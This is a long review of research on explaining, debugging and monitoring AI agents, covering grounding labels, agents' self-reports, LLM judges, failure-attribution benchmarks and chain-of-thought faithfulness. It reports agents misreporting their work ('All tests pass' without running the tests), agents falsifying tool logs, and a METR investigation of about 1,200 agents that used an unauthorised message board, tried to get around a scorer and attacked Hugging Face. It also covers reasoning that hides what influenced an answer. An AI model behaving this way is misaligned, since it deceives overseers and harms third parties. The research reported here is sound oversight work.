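Here β is whether the agent acts as if r were settled, ε_int is whether the agent's own notes or tool inputs support r, and ε_ext is whether something from outside supports r. Each is either yes or no, so there are eight combinations. The examples below are about whether the fare is refundable.

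| Acts as if settled | Own evidence | Outside evidence | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | Reads in the fare rules that the fare is refundable, notes this and pays |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | Notes that the fare is refundable without looking it up, and pays |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | Receives the fare rules and pays without comment |
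| No | No | No | Genuine gap | Has no information yet and looks up the fare rules |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | Pays without any information about refunds |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | Has noted that the fare is refundable, but looks up the rules anyway |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | Receives rules that allow refunds, but keeps looking for a refundable fare |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | Receives the rules and notes what they allow, but keeps looking |

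The flight agent paid without any information about refunds, so the label is "ungrounded". The fare happened to be refundable, but that doesn't change the label, because the method compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence in the trace, not with the outcome. This helps a supervisor because an agent that pays without checking will sooner or later buy a fare that isn't refundable.

The date gets the same label, which is less helpful. The agent paid as if the flight were on 12 May, and nothing in the trace supported that. But the booking summary showed 21 May, which contradicts the requirement, and the method has no label for evidence against a requirement. Someone who read only the labels couldn't tell an unchecked fare from a wrong date. The report includes the booking summary, so a good narrative could still include the discrepancy: "The agent paid for a flight on 21 May, although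 the request was for 12 May. It had not checked whether the fare was refundable."

The method also gives a lot of weight to the agent's own notes. If the agent had written "this fare is refundable" without looking it up, the label would have changed to "self grounded", which Vineis and colleagues count as behaviour that matches the evidence. If it had written the same note and then checked the fare rules, the label would have been "missed internal evidence", which they count as a mismatch, even though checking is more careful. A supervisor should therefore look closely at "self grounded" steps before any irreversible action.

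### How accurate the reports and narratives were

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions, mostly with the help of tools such as web search and a calculator. For 32 of the traces, a human annotator built the same kind of report by hand. The researchers then scored the automatic reports against it:

Report faithfulness = (requirement entries that match the annotator's) / (all the annotator's requirement entries, over all steps)

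The method's reports scored 0.816 on average. For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model the trace, the requirements and the report's format, and asked it to write the whole report in one go. Those reports scored 0.061 on average, and 74% of them scored zero.

The strict matching rule makes the difference look larger, because an entry counted as wrong if any part of it was wrong, including the evidence it cited. If each entry had five parts with independent errors, a model that got each part right 96% of the time would score 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82, and one that got each part right 57% of the time would score 0.57⁵ ≈ 0.06. The directly written reports may therefore have contained a good deal of correct information. Some parts, such as the labels, also follow from others by fixed rules. The method's code applies those rules automatically, while the directly prompted model had to work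 them out.

The method did worst, at 0.644, on eight traces from an outside dataset that mostly recorded the agent's reasoning and didn't show its tool calls explicitly. On the researchers' own two agents, which logged their tool use, it scored 0.904 and 0.842. The missing tool calls are a plausible cause of the lower score, since the method can't cite evidence that wasn't recorded, but eight traces are too few to prove it.

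Human raters then judged narratives from the full method, from the directly written reports, and from a model that was given the raw trace and asked to explain it.

| Narrative written from | Narratives | At least partly faithful to the trace | Complete | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method's report | 32 | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| A directly written report | 31 | 87% | 48% | 55% |
| The raw trace | 23 | 48% | 70% | 22% |

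Narratives written from the raw trace often seemed complete even though about half of them misdescribed the run. Raters found 90% of the narratives written from direct reports at least partly faithful to those reports, but the reports themselves were poor. An evaluator therefore has to check both that the report matches the trace and that the narrative matches the report.

The direct approach also failed to produce a narrative from the raw trace in 99 of the 548 cases, even with up to 20 attempts per trace, while the full method never failed.

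These results are ratings of the text. Vineis and colleagues designed the narratives for end users, but nobody tested whether users who read them catch more of the agent's mistakes or make better decisions. The agents only answered questions, so the results may not carry over to agents that make payments or change files.

### What agents report about their own work

A developer who gives a coding agent a task usually gets back a summary that the agent wrote. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the agents' stated plans and logged actions in 5,851 sessions from real software projects.

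On average, a summary mentioned only 9.4% of the actions in its session. The researchers gave a language model each summary alone and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match with the log.

Both figures mostly reflect how short the summaries were. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims. Each claim could count for at most one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions. Similarly, an accurate list of four actions would score only 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) ≈ 0.13 against a log of 59. Neither measure gives more weight to the actions that matter. A summary of the flight booking that mentioned only the payment and the missing fare check would score badly, but the traveller would learn more from it than from a list of every page the agent opened.

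The comparison with the plans is more interesting. On average, agents never carried out about 28% of the steps they had planned. To find out whether their summaries reflected the plan or the actions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated

Drift = (share of the summary's steps found in the plan, in the same order) − (share of the summary's steps found in the log, in the same order)

Suppose the flight agent plans to search, check the fare rules and pay, but skips the check. Its summary still lists all three steps as done. All three are in the plan but only two are in the log, so the drift is 3/3 − 2/3 = +0.33. A positive value means the summary is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

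Across 2,327 sessions, the median drift was zero, so summaries didn't generally favour the plan. But the more an agent departed from its plan, the more the summary tended to drift towards the plan (rank correlation 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.58), and those are the sessions where a reader most needs to know what the agent really did.

Some of this pattern may come from how the researchers coded the records. They sorted everything into six broad types of action. They classified plans and summaries by their wording, but classified the actions in the log by the tool and command used. If they misclassified a planned step because of its wording, they would probably misclassify the matching claim in the summary the same way. The plan would then seem to match the summary but not the log, even if the agent had done what it planned and reported it correctly.

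Some summaries also contained claims that the log didn't support. One stated "All tests pass" although the agent had never run the tests, and another reported creating a request to merge code that the agent had only inspected. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't establish how common such claims are, because the language model they used to check them was unreliable.

### Language models as judges of explanations

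An LLM judge is a language model that scores outputs in place of a human rater. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used one to decide whether the log supported a claim, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The judge accepted 67% of the claims, while the human coder accepted 36%. Agreement was only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Of the 44 disagreements, 37 were claims that the judge accepted and the human rejected. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how often agents' claims are false.

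Vineis and colleagues' judge was also too lenient. It approved 83% of the narratives written from the raw trace, while human raters approved 22%. It rejected only 3 of the 18 narratives that the humans had rejected.

The lenient judge also ranked the explanations incorrectly, so it wasn't reliable even for comparing them. It approved 91% of the method's narratives, 83% of those from the raw trace and 68% of those from directly written reports. The human raters also put the method first, but they preferred the narratives from directly written reports to those from the raw trace by 55% to 22%.

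The judge seemed to detect unfaithful narratives much better when it had the method's report as a reference, flagging 14 of the 16 that human raters had found unfaithful to the trace. Vineis and colleagues conclude that the report can be a practical substitute for the trace in such checks. However, their percentages imply that the judge also flagged 20 of the 70 narratives that the humans had accepted. It rejected 19 of the 38 accepted narratives from the competing approaches, but only 1 of the 32 from the method itself. The method's narratives are written from its report and will naturally agree with it, so using the report as the reference gives the method an unfair advantage.

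Using the judge on more cases doesn't correct its errors. Over 417 pairs of narratives, it rated the method's narratives only 0.07 points more complete on a four-point scale than those from the raw trace. Human raters found a difference of 0.85 points over 26 pairs. Anyone who plans to use an LLM judge should first have people rate a sample that includes plenty of bad explanations, then report how many of those the judge catches and how many good ones it rejects, separately for each type of explanation.

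### Reconstructing the motives of 1,200 agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain a far larger event from the records it left. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why.

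They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' stated reasoning. To check whether any important agents were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 to an agent in the transcripts, 93 of those to the exact action that posted the message. This makes it unlikely that a large group of agents was missing.

The agents' reasoning and messages indicated mainly that they were looking for information about how the program that scored their work operated, though their actions alone could have suggested that they were trying to steal the answers to their tasks. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and fail them for it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to get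 around. A log of their actions could not have shown that they falsely believed it existed.

The evidence on individual motives is weaker. METR had language-model agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
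| Solutions to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When only one main reason was allowed, about 60% of the agents were labelled with the scorer and about 30% with solutions or other agents' runs. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully and considers these two motives hard to separate, since an agent could also study other runs to learn about the scorer. The labels also depend on what the agents wrote, and stated reasoning can be unfaithful.

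The investigators had to rely on language models because a single transcript could contain many millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also often adopted the agent's point of view. In one case, it reported that an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, without making clear that this was deceptive. METR warns that its own account may therefore be too charitable to the agents.

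The records didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them, and most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Names on the message board didn't reliably identify the agents, because agents chose their own names and one accidentally posted under another's.

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had also falsified some tool records, so the transcript showed a command or result that wasn't real. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out that it missed subtler ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could treat the log as a record that the agent hadn't written, but that assumption fails if an agent can interfere with the system that writes the log. Signing the log wouldn't help if an entry was already false when the system signed it.

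METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. They therefore couldn't rerun it with an assurance that nobody would read its transcripts, to test whether the agents attacked because they expected a check.

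## Finding the step at which an agent's run went wrong

A developer whose agent has failed usually wants to know which step to fix. The wrong date is easy to find in the five-step flight booking, but some of the runs below have more than 100 steps, with several agents taking turns. Researchers have compared failed runs with successful ones to see which kinds of mistakes are associated with failure, and searched individual failed runs for the step that caused the failure.

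### Comparing failed and successful runs

Chaduvula and colleagues wanted to know whether feature attribution, which is used to explain single decisions, also works for agents. They first tried it on a model that classifies job adverts as IT or non-IT. The attributions ranked the words in much the same order after small changes to the data (average rank correlation 0.86), so they were stable, but not necessarily faithful.

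GPT-5, a language model, judged each agent's run against a rubric, which is a fixed list of six rules. It read the trace without access to the outcome and marked which rules the agent had violated. One rule, consistent state tracking, requires the agent's picture of the situation to match what has happened. The flight agent broke this rule when it carried on with 21 May after reading a request for 12 May. The table shows the results for 50 airline customer-service tasks.

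| Violation | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs | Success with it | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent state tracking | 52.6% | 19.4% | 37.5% | 73.5% |
| Actions that don't fit the user's goal | 63.2% | 41.9% | 52.0% | 72.0% |
| Departing from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Failing to notice or recover from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
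| Choosing the wrong tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 64.3% | 61.1% |
| Using a tool incorrectly | 31.6% | 45.2% | 70.0% | 56.7% |

Chaduvula and colleagues summarise the first row as a 49% reduction in the probability of success. This is the relative difference between 73.5% and 37.5%. The absolute difference is 36 percentage points.

Even that difference is uncertain. Only 16 runs were marked for inconsistent state tracking, and 6 of them (37.5%) succeeded, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 65%. An exact test gives p ≈ 0.03 for this row alone, but this is the strongest of the six results. If six independent rules were all unrelated to success, at least one would still produce a result this strong about 15% of the time.

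The percentages also don't match the paper's list of runs. They imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but the list has 28 successes and 22 failures. If the list is right and the analysis counted three failures as successes, the 36-point difference could actually be as small as 27 points (if none of the three had the mark) or as large as 55 (if all three did).

Even a firmer association wouldn't show that losing track of the state caused the failures. A request to rebook four passengers under different fare rules gives an agent more chances to lose track and more chances to fail in other ways. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly supports conclusions about correlation, and that the marks are subjective because they rely on a language model.

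The second set of tasks, which involved finding information on the web, can't settle the question because the agent succeeded on only 2 of 33. It chose the wrong tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. The paper interprets this mistake as one that blocks success completely, but even if it were unrelated to success, there would be a 29% chance that neither success included it.

### What SHAP can reveal about the marks

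Chaduvula and colleagues then reduced each airline run to its six yes/no marks and trained a logistic regression to predict success from them. They applied SHAP, the method based on Shapley values, to this model. The mark for not fitting the user's goal had the largest average attribution (0.473), followed by state tracking (0.422) and incorrect tool use (0.415). The other three averaged 0.122 or less.

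These numbers show which marks the regression relied on to tell successes from failures, but they don't explain the agent's behavior. They can't identify the step at which a run went wrong, because the marks contain no step numbers. Since the information about steps was gone before SHAP was applied, the experiment doesn't directly test the paper's conclusion that attribution is unsuitable for locating failures. A more direct test would compute attributions for one of the agent's own choices, for example to see which words of the request led to the search for 21 May.

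The ranking also needs careful reading. As in the loan model, each attribution is weight × (value − average). If a share p of the runs has a mark, the average size of its attribution is

average size = |weight| × 2p(1 − p)

The goal mark appeared in 25 of 50 runs and the state-tracking mark in 16. Assuming SHAP used the averages of these 50 runs, the weights were about 0.95 for the goal mark and 0.97 for the state-tracking mark. State tracking therefore ranks second only because it was less common. The sizes also don't show the direction of the effect. Incorrect tool use ranks third, but runs with that violation succeeded more often than runs without it.

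Each of the rubric's marks applies to a whole run, although Chaduvula and colleagues argue that the rubric locates failures. They also didn't compare its findings with steps that people had identified as faulty. Research on failure attribution makes that comparison.

### Two definitions of the faulty step

Failure attribution means identifying the step, and where there are several agents the agent, responsible for a failed run. A run can contain many mistakes, so researchers need a rule for choosing one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, choose the earliest step whose correction would have led to success:

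t* = the smallest t for which (the run with step t corrected) succeeds

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, choose the earliest step after which success is no longer possible:

t* = the smallest t for which (every possible continuation after step t) fails

Under the first definition, the flight booking went wrong at step 2, when the agent searched for the wrong date. Under the second, it went wrong at step 5, the payment, because until then the agent could have read the summary and started again.

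A developer who wants to repair the agent needs to find step 2, since a change there would prevent the wrong search. For a live alarm, the second definition is more useful because it gives the deadline for raising the alarm. An alarm at step 3 or 4 still leaves time to save the booking, but one after the payment is too late.

Both definitions become less clear when applied to real runs. The first depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions become correct too. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, let the run continue from the corrected step. The flight agent never checks whether a fare is refundable, so it might buy a non-refundable fare even after searching for the right date. Step 2 would then fail Liao, Zhai and colleagues' version of the test.

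Chen and colleagues add a rule about roles to the second definition. If one agent makes a mistake and another has the job of catching it, the second agent is responsible for missing it. Suppose that at step 4 a checking agent had approved the summary showing 21 May. The rule would select step 4, although the paying agent could still have stopped at step 5.

Errors can also pass through several steps before anyone sees them. *DeFA* (2026) describes a run in which one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appears at step 19. The benchmark's annotators attributed the failure to step 16. To choose between candidate steps, DeFA uses a language model to consider whether each step had a correct alternative available that would have made the run succeed.

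Most studies report two scores. Step accuracy is the share of failed runs for which a method names the right step, and agent accuracy is the share for which it names the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. With a single agent, as in the flight booking, agent accuracy is always 100%.

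### Three ways to search a run

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs. Three experts identified the agent and step responsible for each failure, which took them 84 hours in total. Automatically assembled teams of agents produced 126 of the runs, which had at most 10 steps each. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and had up to 130 steps each.

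The researchers tested three ways of using a language model to search a run:

- **All at once:** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Repeated halving:** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half until one step remains.

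The results below are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, when it didn't have the correct answer to the task.

| Procedure | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

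Reading the whole log helped the model find the right agent. But on the short runs, all three procedures found the right step less often than random choice. On the long runs, the best accuracy at finding the step was 8.8%, or about five runs. Giving the model the correct answer to the task helped somewhat, raising the step-by-step procedure's accuracy on the short runs to 25.5%.

Two of the procedures can't recover if they make an early error. If the step-by-step search wrongly stops at 5% of harmless steps, it has a 23% chance of reaching a mistake at step 30 (0.95²⁹). Repeated halving needs five decisions to search 32 steps, and if each decision is right 80% of the time, the procedure finds the mistake in 33% of runs (0.8⁵).

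An approximate step may be enough for a developer. On the long runs, the all-at-once procedure came within five steps of the correct one 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for the step-by-step procedure. All three procedures also identified which of Magentic-One's agents caused the most failures. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to work on first, even if many of the individual diagnoses are wrong.

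### Accuracy in 2026

The Who&When benchmark recorded each agent's output but not the full input it received. If an agent uses 21 May instead of 12 May, such a log may not show whether it misread the date or was given the wrong one by another agent. Chen and colleagues estimate that, for this reason, at least 21% of the benchmark's failures can't be attributed reliably.

TraceElephant is a benchmark of 220 failed runs with the agents' complete inputs. The best method tested without replay lets a language model look up individual steps as it investigates. Using GPT-4o and given the correct answer to each task, this method found the step where the run went wrong in 30.3% of runs. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to about 17%. Better records helped the same model more than many changes to the search procedure would.

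The all-at-once procedure was also better than the step-by-step one on these runs (28.1% against 16.7%), the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' result for steps. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because their runs had more steps, which made the later stages of the step-by-step search too long for the model. But the all-at-once procedure also did better on Magentic-One's runs, which were hardly longer than those in Who&When (an average of 29.3 calls to the language model, compared with 28.8), so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation.

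Replaying parts of the run raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the faulty step was correctly identified in about seven more runs. The method picks up to three suspicious steps, reruns the agent up to each one, changes the instructions there to avoid the suspected mistake, and checks the next three steps. Because each replay stops there, it can show that the agent's behaviour improved, but not that the run would have succeeded.

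Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One's runs. Step accuracy was 8% for mistakes in the first third of a run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. An early planning mistake may not have visible effects until much later. This makes repair difficult, because most of Magentic-One's failures began early.

Other methods trace how information moves through the run. Liao and colleagues work backwards from the wrong final answer through the steps that contributed to it. They also look for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This gives up to four candidate steps, and a language model then judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

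| Benchmark | How the right step was determined | Best step accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, long runs | Experts reached consensus | 32.8% | Liao and colleagues |
| Who&When, short runs | Experts reached consensus | 50.0% | Liao and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | Experts reached consensus | 33.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| TracerTraj | Automated labelling | 63.3% | Jiang and colleagues |

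On the long runs of Who&When, Liao and colleagues' method beat the previous best by 3.45 percentage points, or two runs out of 58. Their best results again came from GPT-4o. Three newer models scored lower with the same method, between 24.6% and 29.3% on the long runs. The first three rows all rely on an old model, so they are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) report the highest figure, from a small specialised model trained on labelled failures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general language model without this training, scored 32.7% on the same test. But TracerTraj's labels come from an automated process that includes planting faults in runs, so a model trained on these runs may learn to recognise planted faults without becoming equally good at finding natural ones. Jiang and colleagues also report that their model improved other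 methods on data unlike its training data, so it seems to have learned something more general.

### Marking every mistake

A method that identifies only one step would omit the flight agent's failure to check whether the fare was refundable, because that failure did no harm in this run. A developer would still want to know about it. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) therefore had four people with experience in software engineering and debugging mark every error in 148 traces. They found 841 errors, or nearly six per trace, and recorded the location, type, evidence and impact of each.

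The traces came from a team of agents researching questions on the web and a single agent fixing software. About 42% of the errors were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions, and many of these had little impact. The researchers gave the software agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors, so the mix of errors isn't entirely natural.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the 2025 tests, correctly identified both the location and type of 18.3% of errors in the web research tasks and 5.0% of those in the software tasks. The length of the traces was part of the difficulty. Some were several million tokens long, and three of the eight models couldn't process the software traces at all.

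Evaluators should check how a study calculates its score on TRAIL. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines the location score as the share of a method's reported locations that match a real error. A method that correctly reports one error in a trace containing six therefore scores 100%, despite missing five. Random guesses would score about 29%, because 575 of the 1,987 recorded operations contain an error. Studies should also report the share of real errors that a method finds.

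### When experts disagree

All these accuracies depend on the benchmark's labels being correct. In Who&When, the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations and settled those cases through discussion. Chen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure agreement before any discussion. Alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step.

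Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that for many failures, there is no single right answer about which step caused them. They had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Experts can differ because they expect different strategies. If an agent could solve a task either by searching the web or by writing a program, an expert who expected a search may mark the decision to write a program as a mistake.

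These percentages somewhat overstate the disagreement because they leave out the steps that everyone considered harmless. Some disagreements may also be oversights rather than different views of what counts as a mistake. For example, an expert who missed a wrong date on page 40 of a log might agree that it was a mistake if a colleague pointed it out.

Instead of requiring one answer, the researchers rank the steps by how many experts marked them and compare this with a method's ranking. Suppose three experts mark step 2 of the flight booking, two mark step 5 and one marks step 3. A method ranks step 5 first, then step 2, then step 3. In the simplest version of the score, each step's number of marks is divided by log₂(rank + 1), and the total is divided by the best possible total:

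(2/1 + 3/1.585 + 1/2) / (3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2) = 4.39 / 4.76 = 0.92

The method scores 0.92, although ordinary step accuracy would give it 0 for putting step 5 first. So a score of 0.92 on this scale doesn't mean the method is right 92% of the time.

When the scoring gave more weight to steps that all the experts marked, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies improved the results further. In and colleagues conclude that language models looked bad at this task in earlier studies mainly because those studies accepted only one answer.

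The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because their study also used newer models than Zhang and colleagues did and didn't test GPT-4o. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the scoring alone. Chen and colleagues kept the single right answer and still got much better results from GPT-4o by giving it complete inputs, so missing information explains part of the earlier failure.

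Language models also disagree when they create the labels. For *ReCast* (2026), three models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) labelled 1,496 failed runs. All three chose the same step in 51% of them, and two of the three agreed in another 23%. People reviewed the remaining 26%. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a label is correct if they tend to make the same mistakes, and a method that scores well against their labels may only be good at imitating the models.

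When the agent can be rerun, a developer can test a suspected step. For the flight, the developer can restart the agent at step 2 with the correct date, perhaps 20 times, on a copy of the booking site that takes no real payments. The developer should also restart it 20 times from the same point without the correction. If 17 of the corrected runs succeed and only 2 of the others do, the date was very probably the problem. If 15 of the uncorrected runs succeed as well, the agent usually gets the date right by itself, and the original error was an occasional slip. A developer who had done only one corrected rerun could have mistaken the correction for a reliable fix.

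## Monitoring an agent through its stated reasoning

Rerunning the flight booking can show which step went wrong, but only after the agent has paid. Stated reasoning, the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers or acts, could give an earlier warning. If the agent writes "The user wants to fly on 21 May" before it searches, a monitor that can see the user's request can spot a wrong date and raise an alarm three steps before the payment. The monitor can be a person, but is usually another language model. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring stated reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*), although this is the company's judgement in hindsight and not a test result.

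Stated reasoning looks like an explanation because it gives reasons, in order, before the action, and many researchers treat it as one. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built such reasoning into their models or datasets also regarded it as a way to make models interpretable.

But the stated reasoning can differ from what the model computed. Davies and Bearman describe models that settle on an answer early and then write reasons that lead to it. A model may also need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words don't reflect it. The flight agent might have taken 21 May from an old email and then written that the user prefers that date.

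### Hint experiments

Nobody can read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. Researchers therefore plant a cause that they know about and check whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
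4. Check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts earlier tests of whether models' reasoning mentions what changed their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that features such as a supposed expert's suggestion changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that an unmentioned feature shouldn't affect an answer that depends only on the written reasoning, so these answers must have depended on something else too. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint and found that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so long reasoning isn't evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

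Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A language model then judged whether the reasoning in each case depended on the hint. The judge found that it did in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was only weakly related to its result. A second procedure counted any reasoning that contained certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of language models.

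| Hint | Counted as faithful by the single judge | Counted as faithful by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

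The professor's hint has the best result under the keyword search and the second worst under the judge. Reasoning can mention the professor in passing and then argue for the answer on other grounds, and the keyword search counts this as faithful while the judge does not. A claim that a model's reasoning is "97% faithful" therefore means little unless it comes with the rule for what counts as faithful.

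These results don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% earlier, but Young used more explicit hints and defined acknowledgment more broadly, and the model itself may have changed. For newer models, most evidence comes from their developers. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's recent reports still show some unfaithful reasoning, though less in more powerful models, and no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

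*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that leaving out a hint isn't the same as being unfaithful. Equating the two assumes that a model's internal computation can be written out neatly as a series of steps. This is a fair objection to calling the reasoning false, since it may only be incomplete. But incomplete reasoning is still a problem for a supervisor if the missing part would have raised the alarm.

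### Legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a person could use a model's stated reasoning, rather than whether that reasoning is faithful. A language model rates each piece of reasoning from 0 to 4 on two scales, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question can follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the reasoning contains every step this person would need to reach the same answer.

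Suppose someone asks a model in English whether the lender will approve the refused applicant. The reasoning "12 − 10 + 4 = 6, which is below the approval line of 10, so no" would get full marks for both legibility and coverage. The same reasoning in German would get 0 for legibility, because it isn't in the user's language, and 4 for coverage. "The score is 6, so no" is fully legible but leaves out most of the steps.

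Emmons and colleagues checked the rater by damaging good reasoning. Encoding the text or filling it with nonsense lowered the legibility score, and removing steps lowered the coverage score. They then rated five models on difficult problems in science, mathematics and logic. The scores below are percentages of the maximum, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater and then with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Legibility (Pro) | Coverage (Pro) | Legibility (Flash) | Coverage (Flash) |
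|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 | 93.6 | 94.0 |

The scores are so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models. Changing the rater lowered Qwen3's legibility score by 3.7 points, more than the gap between the best and worst models with the original rater. Emmons and colleagues mainly want a baseline, so that developers notice if a later model's reasoning becomes harder to read.

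The ratings covered only problems that the models had solved correctly. These were hard problems, because a model can answer an easy one without using the reasoning it writes down. High scores are therefore weak evidence about routine steps, such as copying a date into a search form. They also don't show that the reasoning is faithful, because a model that took its answer from a hint and then wrote a complete, readable derivation could get full marks.

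### Measuring what a monitor can detect

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour from what it is allowed to see. A monitor can make two kinds of error, so evaluators need its sensitivity, the share of bad cases it catches, and its specificity, the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. Several recent studies multiply them into a score called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as

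g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor that flags 95% of bad cases and doesn't flag 99% of harmless ones scores 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. A monitor that flags everything catches every bad case but also flags every harmless one, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0.

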